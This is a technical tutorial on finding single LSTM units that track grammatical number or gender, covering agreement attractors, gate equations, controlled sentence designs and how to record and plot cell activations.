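# Plotting single LSTM units across a sentence to find those that track number or gender

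## Agreement and the parts of an LSTM unit

In the sentence "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb is "greet", not "greets", because its subject, "boys", is plural. Three words separate the subject from the verb, and the last of them, "car", is a singular noun. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. A recurrent language model reads a sentence one word at a time and cannot go back to earlier words. To predict the correct verb form, something inside the network must therefore still differ depending on whether the sentence began with "the boys" or "the boy".

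One way to look for that something is to record each network unit's value at every word and plot those values across the sentence. Most of this work concerns LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design from the 1990s in which every unit has its own small memory. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) uses the sentence about the boys to illustrate its tests of a network with 1,300 such units.

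### Agreement and attractors

Agreement is the grammatical match between a noun and a later word. English verbs show it mostly in the third person present, which has one form for a singular subject ("the key is") and another for a plural one ("the keys are"). The two words can be far apart. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, extend "the girl thinks" to "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks". The verb stays singular even though the noun just before it, "friends", is plural.

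The noun "friends" is an attractor, which is a noun that comes between the two agreeing words and differs in number or gender from the noun that controls the agreement. In the sentence about the boys, the attractor is "car". Attractors lead people to make mistakes too. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) describe classic experiments in which volunteers continue an opening such as "the keys to the cabinet". Volunteers wrongly use "is" instead of "are" more often when the second noun differs in number from the subject.

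A simple rule, making the verb agree with the latest noun, often works because many sentences are short and put the subject right beside its verb. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained a network that received only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and had to predict the number of the coming verb. On Wikipedia sentences it was wrong less than 5% of the time. But when the latest noun is an attractor, the simple rule always fails, and the nouns-only network failed on 40% to 46% of such cases, depending on which kinds of noun it received. A high score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a network has tracked the subject, so experimenters build sentences in which the subject and the latest noun vary independently.

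Gender agreement poses the same problem in languages that have it. In the Italian "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy near the mother is pretty"), an example from Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, the adjective must be the masculine "bello", not the feminine "bella", to match "bambino". The feminine "madre" is the attractor. *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2025) uses French sentences such as "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where "robe" is feminine and "sac" masculine. All four nouns are singular, so the subject and attractor in each sentence differ in gender but not number. Gender also has an advantage that Sukumaran and colleagues point out, which is that it belongs to the word and seldom follows from the meaning, just as nothing about a dress makes "robe" feminine.

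### Scoring a next-word predictor

A language model gives a probability to a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w_1 … w_n) = p(w_1) × p(w_2 | w_1) × … × p(w_n | w_1 … w_(n−1))

The upright bar means "given". After "the boys near the car", the model of Gulordava and colleagues outputs a probability for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary. Its training consisted of predicting the next word of Wikipedia text, with no labels for subjects, verbs or number. To test agreement, an experimenter feeds in the sentence up to the verb and compares just two of the 50,000 probabilities. The model passes if

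P(greet | the boys near the car) > P(greets | the boys near the car)

A model scores 1 or 0 on each sentence, and its accuracy is the average over many sentences. Random guessing gives 50%. Linzen and colleagues scored their language models this way in 2016, and later studies of agreement have used the same method.

The rule depends only on which of the two forms has the higher probability. Neither has to be a likely next word. Gulordava and colleagues report that in grammatical nonsense sentences, neither form ever had the highest probability of all words. The size of the margin does not matter either, so probabilities of 0.0021 for the right form and 0.0020 for the wrong one score the same as 0.0021 and 0.0001. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues therefore also compute the right form's share of the two probabilities, p_correct / (p_correct + p_wrong), which is 0.51 in the first case and 0.95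 in the second.

In English, the plural verb form "greet" is also the infinitive and the form used after "I" and "you", so it is more common in text than "greets". A network that kept no information about the subject and relied on word frequency would predict "greet", and would be right whenever the subject was plural. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the uneven scores of the model they studied, which reached 92.0% with a plural subject and singular attractor but 87.2% with a singular subject and plural attractor. When the two nouns matched in number, it scored about 99% for both singular and plural.

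Linzen and colleagues found that even a very large Google language model, with 8,192 units in each layer, chose the wrong verb form in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. They concluded that predicting the next word was not enough to teach a network agreement. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues tuned their training more carefully and, with 650 units per layer, clearly beat Google's model on the same sentences. On their own long-distance test, their models averaged 81.0% in English and 92.1% in Italian, compared with 94.5% for human volunteers in Italian. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues later examined the English model unit by unit.

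### One unit at one word

That model has two layers of 650 units. A unit is one memory cell with three gates and a single output value. At word number t, it computes two things:

C_t = f_t × C_(t−1) + i_t × c_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(C_t)

Researchers often write these equations for a whole layer at once, but for one unit every symbol is a single number:

- C_t is the cell state, the value the unit stores after word t, and C_(t−1) is the value it stored after the word before.
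- c_t, with a small c, is the candidate, a value between −1 and 1 that the unit could write at this word.
- f_t is the forget gate. The name misleads, since 1 means that the unit keeps all of its old value and 0 that it keeps none.
- i_t is the input gate, which sets how much of the candidate enters the cell.
- o_t is the output gate, which sets how much of the stored value leaves it.
- h_t is the hidden state, the value the unit passes on to the rest of the network.

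All three gates lie between 0 and 1. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) gives the usual computation for the gates and the candidate. Each gate takes a weighted sum of the current input and all the hidden states in its own layer at the previous word, then passes the sum through the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which yields a number between 0 and 1. Because the sum includes the hidden states of other units, one unit can open or close another's gates. The candidate comes from a similar sum passed through tanh. For a unit in the upper layer, the current input is the output of the lower layer. Training sets the weights, and the gates then vary from word to word because their inputs do.

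Take a made-up unit that stores plural as a positive number and singular as a negative one. After "the boys near the" it holds 0.80. The next word is "car", and the candidate is −0.90. Suppose the forget gate is at 0.95 and the input gate at 0.05:

C_t = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × (−0.90) = 0.760 − 0.045 = 0.715

The stored value is still positive, so the plural has survived the attractor. Now exchange the two gates, with 0.05 for the forget gate and 0.95 for the input gate:

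C_t = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × (−0.90) = 0.040 − 0.855 = −0.815

The unit now holds the number of "car" because its gates had different values. The word, the candidate and the earlier memory were the same in both cases.

A forget gate slightly below 1 can also shrink the stored value considerably over a sentence, because the gate multiplies that value again at each word. A gate that stays at 0.95 leaves 86% of the original value after three words and 60% after ten. A gate that stays at 0.5 leaves 12.5% after three words.

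According to the tutorial and survey *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), the original LSTM of 1997 had only input and output gates, and Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000. Without it, f_t is always 1, so a unit can add to its memory but never clear it. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, tested eight variants of the standard design, each with one change, on speech, handwriting and music. They found that the forget gate and the tanh applied to the stored value were the most critical parts.

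### Cell state against hidden state

Each unit therefore has two values to plot, C and h, and they can look very different. In the example the unit held 0.715 after "car", and tanh(0.715) is 0.614, so h is 0.55 with the output gate at 0.9 and 0.03 with the gate at 0.05. If a sentence with a singular subject leaves −0.715 in the same cell, the two curves are 1.43 apart on a plot of C. On a plot of h with the output gate at 0.05, they are 0.06 apart, which a reader would take for no difference.

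In the equations that Karpathy and colleagues give, the gates and candidates of other units depend on hidden states, not cell states, so a value behind a closed output gate affects no other unit and no prediction until the gate opens. This suits grammatical number, because the subject's number is needed to predict the verb but is of little use at "near". The tanh can also hide changes in the cell state. It maps 2 and 3 to 0.96 and 0.995, so even with the output gate fully open, a large change in the cell may barely change h.

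A closed output gate hides the contribution of a particular unit at a particular word, but number can still be read from the hidden states of the whole layer. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained simple classifiers to identify the number of the main verb from all the values of one layer together. In the second layer, on sentences where the language model chose the right verb form, the classifiers were correct 91% of the time from the cell states and 90% from the hidden states, averaged over the words of the sentence. If output gates hid number throughout the layer, accuracy from the hidden states should have been much lower. A flat h curve still does not show that a single unit stores nothing, which is enough reason to start with C when plotting single units.

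### Why study LSTMs

Transformers have replaced LSTMs as the leading language models. A Transformer draws on earlier words directly, through a mechanism called attention, and has no cell state that it updates from word to word. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds and found that an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach modest prediction accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach better accuracy. Recurrent memory is still used, though. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, report that a redesigned LSTM matches or beats comparable Transformers with up to 7 billion parameters. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists released models that mix recurrent layers with attention, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear.

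The older LSTM design is attractive because its memory is explicit and small. The 1,300-unit model carries only 1,300 cell states and 1,300 hidden states from one word to the next, and each cell has gates that show when it stored new information and when it kept what it had. Sukumaran and colleagues call LSTMs "effective minimal models" for studying how a network represents grammar. Work on Transformers usually needs an extra step. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) had to train separate networks to translate a small Transformer's hidden states into longer lists of more readable features before they could find those for plural nouns and plural verbs.

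### A few units or many

The classifiers of Giulianelli and colleagues take 650 values as input at once, so their success doesn't show which units in the layer encode number. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues distinguish local, sparse and distributed coding by the fraction of active units that carry a piece of information. In a local code, one or two units carry it, like the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a neuron that responds to one's grandmother and to little else. In a distributed code, the information lies in a pattern across many units, and each unit alone carries little of it.

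A network can use a distributed code, which spreads each concept across several units. Solinsky and Pakhomov imagine a network with three positions that represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). As long as the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, one can replace these vectors with (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. No single position then stands for "singular", and a plot of any one position mixes all three concepts.

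Besides adding and multiplying by fixed weights, an LSTM applies gates to each cell separately. A value spread over a hundred cells therefore survives intact only if a hundred forget gates stay near 1 together, whereas a value in one cell depends on a single forget gate. This gives some reason to expect local codes for features that must last, but does not guarantee them. Karpathy and colleagues had already found encouraging examples in LSTMs that read text letter by letter, including one cell that switched on inside quotation marks and another whose value fell steadily over the length of a line. Local and distributed codes can also coexist, as Sukumaran and colleagues stress, so finding one clear unit does not rule out a fainter copy of the same information elsewhere.

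If a few units carry the subject's number, at least one of the 1,300 sets of curves will show the sentences with "boys" and "boy" separating at the subject and staying apart past "car", up to the verb. If the number is spread across hundreds of units, each plot will show at most a slight gap, mixed with the effects of whatever else that unit responds to.

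## Choosing the sentences to run through the model

Suppose one unit's value jumps at "boys" in "the boys near the car greet the guy" and stays high until the verb. The unit may be storing the fact that the subject is plural. It may instead be responding to the word "boys", to nouns for people, to whatever word comes second, to words of a certain frequency, or to any subject whose verb hasn't appeared yet. All these properties occur together in this sentence, so the curve fits every explanation equally well.

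Also running "the boy near the car greets the guy" can rule out several explanations for the jump at "boys". The second word is still a noun for a person and the subject of a later verb, so if the curve now stays low, neither position nor structure can explain the jump. But "boy" and "boys" differ in more than number. The model of Gulordava and colleagues treats each word as a separate vocabulary item and has no access to its letters, so a unit could respond to "boys" for reasons unrelated to the plural. The two words also differ in frequency. The remedy is to repeat the comparison with many nouns, including some, such as "parent" and "parents", whose plural is probably more common than the singular.

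### Two nouns, four conditions

More nouns do not help against a unit that simply follows the latest noun. For that, the second noun has to vary independently of the subject, which gives four conditions:

| Condition | Sentence | Second noun |
|---|---|---|
| SS | the boy near the car greets the guy | congruent |
| SP | the boy near the cars greets the guy | incongruent |
| PS | the boys near the car greet the guy | incongruent |
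| PP | the boys near the cars greet the guy | congruent |

Let x_SP be a unit's average value in condition SP at the last word before the verb, and likewise for the other three. Three comparisons then use all four averages:

Subject effect = (x_PS + x_PP)/2 − (x_SS + x_SP)/2

Second-noun effect = (x_SP + x_PP)/2 − (x_SS + x_PS)/2

Mismatch effect = (x_SP + x_PS)/2 − (x_SS + x_PP)/2

Four made-up units show how they work:

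| Unit | SS | SP | PS | PP | Subject effect | Second-noun effect | Mismatch effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the subject's number | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the latest noun | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Counts plural nouns | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Responds to a mismatch | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

If you plot only SS and PP, the first three units all show a gap, and any of them could look like a subject tracker. The most useful single pair is SP and PS, because the unit that holds the subject's number is higher in PS, the one that follows the latest noun is higher in SP, and the other two show no difference.

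SS and SP both begin "the boy near the", and a trained LSTM computes the same values from the same words and starting state, so their curves must be identical until "car" or "cars". If they differ earlier, there is a mistake in the code or the sentences. Sentences with singular and plural subjects also differ at the verb ("greets" or "greet"), so a gap that first appears there may reflect only the verb's form. The evidence for memory has to come from the words between the subject and the verb.

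Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, keep all four conditions, not just the two harder, incongruent ones, because a model can also fail when the nouns match. For instance, it might assign a higher probability to a plural verb whenever a sentence contains several nouns, which is correct for "the boy and the girl greet".

Results also need to be reported separately for each condition. A model that always predicts "is" scores 100% in SS and SP and 0% in PS and PP. One that matches the verb to the nearest noun scores 100% in SS and PP and 0% in SP and PS. Both average 50%. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) found that small Transformers go through roughly these two stages during training. They first tended to predict the more frequent verb form, which was "is" over "are" but "admire" over "admires". Then they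 followed the nearest noun, which raised accuracy in some conditions and lowered it in others. The overall average showed little of this.

### Seven patterns

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues built their sentences from seven patterns. In the pattern names, "PP" stands for prepositional phrase, not for the plural-plural condition.

| Pattern | Example | Words between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
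| Simple | the boy greets the guy | 0 |
| Adv | the boy probably greets the guy | 1 |
| 2Adv | the boy most probably greets the guy | 2 |
| CoAdv | the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy | 3 |
| NamePP | the boy near Pat greets the guy | 2 |
| NounPP | the boy near the car greets the guy | 3 |
| NounPPAdv | the boy near the car kindly greets the guy | 4 |

They filled these patterns at random from pools of 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs, 10 adverbs, 5 prepositions, 10 proper names and 10 location nouns. They chose the words so that no combination would be absurd. The first five patterns have two conditions each, because a name like "Pat" is always singular, and the last two have four each, for a total of 18 conditions. Each condition has 600 sentences, which makes 10,800 sentences in all.

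CoAdv and NounPP both put three words between subject and verb, but only NounPP adds a noun, so comparing them separates the effect of the noun from that of distance. Distance alone clearly does not make these sentences hard for the intact model, which scored 98.7% on CoAdv with a singular subject and 99.3% with a plural one, well above its NounPP scores with an attractor. Adding an adverb after the attractor raised accuracy from 87.2% to 91.2% in SP and from 92.0% to 99.2% in PS, even though it made the sentence longer. The lowest score, 68.9%, came from a short pattern with a plural subject and a name, as in "the boys near Pat".

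NounPP is the pattern to start with because, of the seven, it is the simplest with a second noun that can be singular or plural. That noun comes from a separate pool of locations, so a unit that tracks only the number of nouns for people could be mistaken for one that tracks the subject's number. The Italian version by Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues draws both nouns from a single pool of 20 nouns for people.

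A more serious gap is that the subject is the first noun and the second word in all seven patterns, so a unit that stored the number of the first noun, whatever its role, would produce perfect curves. Linzen and colleagues had dealt with this in 2016, in a 50-unit network that they trained specifically to predict the number of the next verb. They compared "the toys of the boy", where the next verb agrees with "toys", with "the toys that the boy", where it agrees with "boy", as in "the toys that the boy likes". They had 80 sentences, from four number combinations, two structures and ten sets of words, and averaged each unit's values over the ten sets. One unit kept the number of "toys" after "of" but dropped it at "that" and then stored the number of "boy", which a unit tracking only the first noun would not do.

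### Built sentences and corpus sentences

Instead of building sentences, one can search a corpus for them. Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million test cases by looking for present-tense verbs in Wikipedia. Such sentences vary far more than those built from a template and resemble the model's training text. But most are easy, as the success of the nouns-only network showed, and 68% of their subjects are singular. Meaning can also reveal the correct verb form. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", an example from Gulordava and colleagues, a model could choose "bark" by associating barking with dogs rather than neighbourhoods.

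Hard cases are rare, and finding them requires a grammatical analysis of each sentence. Marvin and Linzen point out that automatic analysis becomes less accurate as sentences get more complex, while hand-checked collections may hold too few difficult examples. For their English test set, Gulordava and colleagues used a hand-checked collection, required at least three words between the agreeing words, and ended up with 41 sentences. Marvin and Linzen instead used templates to generate about 350,000 sentence pairs.

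A mixed corpus set can also hide a unit's importance. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues silenced units one at a time and found one whose loss reduced accuracy to near chance on constructed sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor. On a corpus set derived from that of Linzen and colleagues, silencing the same unit lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points, although silencing a unit for plural subjects had a clear effect. This may be partly because the score averages over sentences that don't depend on the singular unit. If one corpus sentence in five depended on it, a loss of 33 points on those sentences would lower the overall score by less than 7.

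Gulordava and colleagues replaced every content word in corpus sentences with a random word of the same grammatical form, so that "it presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". This keeps the natural sentence structure but removes most of the clues from meaning. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.1% in English and from 92.1% to 85.5% in Italian, so meaning and familiar word combinations had probably helped, but the models did not depend on them entirely. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) goes further and replaces the subject with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs". Its template allows up to three attractors, with 700 sentence pairs for each number of attractors.

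When searching through 1,300 units, it is better to start with constructed sentences, because a difference between conditions then has few possible causes. Corpus sentences are more useful afterwards, for checking whether a unit behaves the same way outside the template. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) follow this order with a Transformer in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They look for units on 400 template pairs, test them on separate template sentences, and then test them on natural sentences from Wikipedia. The separate template set matters as much as the natural one, because a unit chosen as the best of many on one set of sentences will look better on that set than it really is. For other languages, *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) has 128,321 corpus-derived pairs in 101 languages, covering number, person and gender.

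### Sentences for gender

For gender, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues keep the NounPP design but replace singular and plural with masculine and feminine, which gives the conditions MM, MF, FM and FF. The word that must agree with the subject is now an adjective instead of a verb, so the earlier "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" is an MF sentence. Their list has ten masculine and ten feminine nouns, many of them matched pairs such as "ragazzo" (boy) and "ragazza" (girl). Grammatical gender always matches the person's sex in this list, which is a drawback because a unit that tracked the meanings "male" and "female" would look like a unit for grammatical gender.

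French nouns for things avoid that problem, but "robe" (dress) has no masculine form, so the comparison is always between different words and a large set of nouns is essential. The 2025 French test set by Sukumaran and colleagues covers agreement between noun and adjective ("la robe est bleue", the dress is blue) and between noun and participle ("la robe est tombée", the dress fell). A unit that stores gender in general should behave similarly in both. One part of the set puts 1 to 11 words between the agreeing words, as in "la robe que j'aime beaucoup est bleue" (the dress that I like a lot is blue). The longer sentences show whether a stored value fades, as it does when the forget gate stays slightly below 1. Another part adds a second noun and varies the number and gender of both nouns, giving 4 × 4 = 16 combinations.

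Articles cause a difficulty that English "the" does not. In the singular, French "le" is masculine and "la" feminine, so the curves of a gender plot can separate before the noun arrives, and the unit may be storing the article's gender. The plural "les" is the same for both. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022), in *Do LSTMs See Gender?*, used this to test whether a model leans on articles, averaging over five trained copies:

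| Example | Articles that show gender | Noun-adjective | Noun-participle |
|---|---|---|---|
| la robe avec le sac | both | 91% | 97% |
| les robes avec les sacs | neither | 86% | 92% |
| la robe avec les sacs | subject's only | above 95% | above 95% |
| les robes avec le sac | attractor's only | above 95% | above 95% |

Without a second noun, accuracy was at least 98% in both singular and plural, so plurals are not hard in themselves. The five-point drop from the first row to the second suggests that the model uses the articles when there is a second noun, but the last row doesn't fit this well. The only article that shows gender there belongs to the noun that isn't the subject, so a model that relied heavily on articles should have done worst, yet it did about as well as in the row above. The article effect is plausible but modest, and the difference in number may help the model distinguish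 the two nouns.

A later experiment shows more directly that an article can be enough for a model to learn a noun's gender. In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) made new nouns by averaging the learned vectors of a feminine and a masculine noun, such as "bague" (ring) and "bracelet". After one or two training sentences in which only "le" or "la" showed the new noun's gender, the model could choose the matching adjective in sentences without that article, though it was biased towards the masculine.

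For plotting, the safest French sentences therefore have "les" before both nouns. If the curves separate at the noun, the noun itself must have supplied the gender. Singular sentences also work if the nouns begin with a vowel, because "le" and "la" both shorten to "l'", as in "l'arbre" (tree, masculine) and "l'assiette" (plate, feminine).

### Separating depth from position

A syntax unit, which follows sentence structure rather than number or gender, needs different sentences again. One measure of structure is syntactic depth, the number of phrases that are still open at a given word. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues give this example:

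| Word | Ten | really | ecstatic | cousins | of | four | teachers | are | quickly | laughing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Depth rises almost in step with word position up to "teachers", so a unit that only counted words would look like a syntax unit. Depth and position diverge only at "are", where the long subject ends.

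To break the link, they generated 300 sentences of every length from 2 to 25 words, 7,200 in all, and labelled each word with its depth. They then selected single words rather than whole sentences, drawing evenly from every combination of positions 7 to 12 with depths 3 to 8. In the example, "teachers" (position 7, depth 6), "quickly" (9, 3) and "laughing" (10, 4) would qualify, while "are" is too shallow. This gave 4,033 word positions from 1,303 sentences, or about 112 for each of the 36 combinations. Since each depth is equally common at each position, a unit that only counts words has the same average value at every depth and won't appear to track depth. Common words such as "of" may still cluster at certain depths and skew the results, so they included word frequency as a separate factor in the analysis, but it made almost no difference.

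### Eight sentences to start with

The following set uses the two-by-two design and also varies the words, position and structure. Sentences 1 to 4 are NounPP. Sentences 5 to 8 begin with an extra clause, so the subject of the final verb is the second noun and the sixth word. The last four columns show the sign that four kinds of unit would have at the last word before the final verb. This assumes that plus means plural or, in the final column, that "boys" has occurred.

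| | Condition | Words before the verb | Correct verb | Subject's number | Latest noun's number | First noun's number | The word "boys" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SS | the boy near the car | greets | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | SP | the boy near the cars | greets | − | + | − | − |
| 3 | PS | the boys near the car | greet | + | − | + | + |
| 4 | PP | the boys near the cars | greet | + | + | + | + |
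| 5 | SS | the pilot says that the teacher behind the tree | knows | − | − | − | − |
| 6 | SP | the pilot says that the teacher behind the trees | knows | − | + | − | − |
| 7 | PS | the pilot says that the teachers behind the tree | know | + | − | − | − |
| 8 | PP | the pilot says that the teachers behind the trees | know | + | + | − | − |

Sentences 2 and 3 reveal a unit that follows the latest noun. Sentences 7 and 8 reveal one that either stores the first noun's number or responds to "boys", but the set doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities. Every word must be in the model's vocabulary, because otherwise "teacher" and "teachers" may both become the same unknown-word marker, and their number is lost before it reaches any unit.

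Eight sentences are enough to test the code and reject a bad candidate, but too few to find a good one. If each unit's eight signs were independent coin tosses, the chance of matching the subject column, or its exact reverse, would be 2 in 256, and about ten of the 1,300 units would match by luck. With sixteen sentences, the expected number falls to 0.04. In practice the signs are not independent, because a noun that distorts a unit's activation will do so in every condition, so the extra sentences should use new nouns.

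## Recording the activations and drawing the plots

The experimenter has to choose the values an LSTM's cells hold before it reads the first word of a sentence. Setting them all to zero is easiest, but a trained model seldom starts a sentence from zeros, because in running text nearly every sentence follows another. Jumelet (2020) notes in *diagNNose*, which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, that LSTM language models perform better if they first read a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues first ran a few unrelated sentences through the model.

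Whatever opening text is used, the experimenter saves the network's state after it and restores that state before each test sentence. Otherwise, each sentence starts with the state left by the previous one. If a file lists all the PS sentences together, each one after the first follows another sentence with a plural subject, and the singular and plural curves may separate at the opening "the", before the subject appears.

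### The recording loop

```
turn dropout off
state = zeros
for word in opening_text:
    state = step(word, state)
start = copy(state)

for sentence in sentences:
    state = copy(start)
    for t, word in enumerate(sentence.words):
        state, gates, candidate = step(word, state)
        store C, h, i, f, o and candidate
            with sentence number, condition and t

for each unit, quantity, condition and t:
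    mean, sd = average and spread over sentences
draw mean against t, one line per condition,
    with a band from mean - sd to mean + sd
```

Dropout is a training technique that sets random values to zero. If it stays on during recording, the same words give different values on each run. Every NounPP sentence begins with "the", so at that word all the lines must coincide and the band must have no width. Checking this catches both active dropout and a missing reset.

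The loop feeds in one word at a time because the built-in LSTM in PyTorch, a neural network library, returns the upper layer's h for every word but C only after the last one. It doesn't return the gates, so `step` computes them from the model's weights, using the equations for a single unit. The C and h from `step` should match those from the built-in LSTM up to rounding error. If they don't, a likely cause is that the code uses one gate's block of weights for another gate.

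Giulianelli and colleagues stored C, h and the three gates in both layers, which makes ten sets of values per word. The candidate is worth storing too, because computing it afterwards from C and the gates means dividing by the input gate, which is often close to 0. Storing all six quantities for 1,300 units across the 2,400 NounPP sentences, at eight words each, takes about 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. For larger collections, Jumelet's library can write the values to disk as it computes them.

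The value stored at a word is the unit's value after the model has read that word. The prediction of "greet" in "the boys near the car greet" therefore depends on the values at "car".

In a template, the fifth word is always the second noun, so averaging activations by position works. Corpus sentences have to be aligned by grammatical role instead. Giulianelli and colleagues kept only Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb and an attractor three words after the subject, and counted positions from the subject. This excludes most of the corpus. Models that split words into pieces can also misalign positions. Jumelet gives the example of RoBERTa, a Transformer that receives "confuses" as "conf" and "uses", which would shift every later word by one position.

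### One line per condition

For each unit they examined closely, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues plotted the candidate, input gate, forget gate, cell state and output gate in separate panels. Red lines show singular subjects, blue lines show plural subjects, and dashed lines show incongruent conditions. Each point is the mean over all sentences in a condition, and the error bars show the standard deviation.

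For a unit that seemed to follow sentence structure, they drew a single line averaged over all the sentences of a pattern. This suits a unit whose value should not depend on number, but it cannot show whether it does, because any gap between singular and plural would only make the error bars longer. Plotting each condition as a separate line once would be enough to check.

The band should show the standard deviation, which measures how much the unit's activation varies from sentence to sentence. The standard error measures how precisely the mean is known, and it is smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of sentences. With 600 sentences that factor is about 24, so even a unit whose activation varies widely would have a narrow band. The standard error would also be too small here, because the 600 sentences reuse the same 20 subject nouns and are not independent.

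### An average that hides two groups

A hypothetical unit stores plural as 0.80 and singular as −0.80, and is recorded on 600 PS sentences, 120 for each of the five prepositions. The unit keeps the subject's number with four of the prepositions, but after "behind" it switches to the number of the second noun.

| PS sentences | Number | Subject | Preposition | "the" | Second noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
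| Four other prepositions | 480 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "behind" | 120 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Average | 600 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The attractor leaves the value at 0.80 in 480 sentences and reverses it to −0.80 in the other 120, so the last average is (480 × 0.80 − 120 × 0.80) / 600 = 0.48. A plot of averages therefore makes it look as if the attractor weakens the stored plural by 40% in every sentence.

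A band of one standard error would run from 0.45 to 0.51 and make the wrong reading look certain. The standard deviation is 0.64, so a band of one standard deviation would run from −0.16 to 1.12. That width is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that there are two groups, because a single broad cluster of values around 0.48 could have the same standard deviation. The two groups become visible if one draws about fifty individual sentences as thin lines behind the average, or plots a histogram of the values at the second noun. One can then colour the lines by preposition, by noun or by whether the model chose the right verb, until a colouring matches the groups.

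Giulianelli and colleagues found such a split in a whole layer rather than a single unit. They tested their classifiers for the second layer's cell states separately on sentences where the model chose the right verb form and sentences where it chose the wrong one. Accuracy dipped slightly at the attractor in the first group but fell below chance after it in the second. Pooling all the sentences would have made accuracy appear to drop moderately throughout. The groups also differed at the subject, before any attractor, so part of the problem was how the model first stored the number.

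Splitting the sentences by whether the model predicted the right verb will not separate the groups for every unit. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues noticed that the two units most important for number nearly always held the right value, even when the model predicted the wrong verb.

### Choosing what goes on the axes

The cell state C is better for finding what a unit stores, and the hidden state h for finding what it passes on. *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019) took an LSTM with two layers of 300 units and trained a simple classifier on each kind of internal value to predict the next word. The LSTM itself had a perplexity of 66.5, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing among. The classifier trained on the upper layer's h came close, at 70, but the perplexity of the one trained on the upper layer's C was orders of magnitude higher.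 Much of what the cells hold is evidently for later words, or is unusable until the output gates have filtered it. A large gap on a plot of C is therefore weak evidence about the model's prediction of the very next word.

**Raw values or differences.** Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues generated a singular and a plural version of each sentence, so one can subtract the two versions and plot the difference. Suppose a unit has these values at the subject:

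| | Singular | Plural | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy, boys | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| parent, parents | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The raw averages are −0.2 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the bands touch. The difference is exactly 0.8 for both nouns. Subtraction removes the effect of the individual noun and makes a small but consistent effect of number much easier to see. But it doesn't show that the unit's value is 0.2 after both "boy" and "parents", so the rest of the network cannot separate singular from plural using this unit alone. A difference plot also can't distinguish a unit that moves up for plural and down for singular from one that moves only for singular. Difference plots are useful for finding an effect, but the raw values are needed to understand it.

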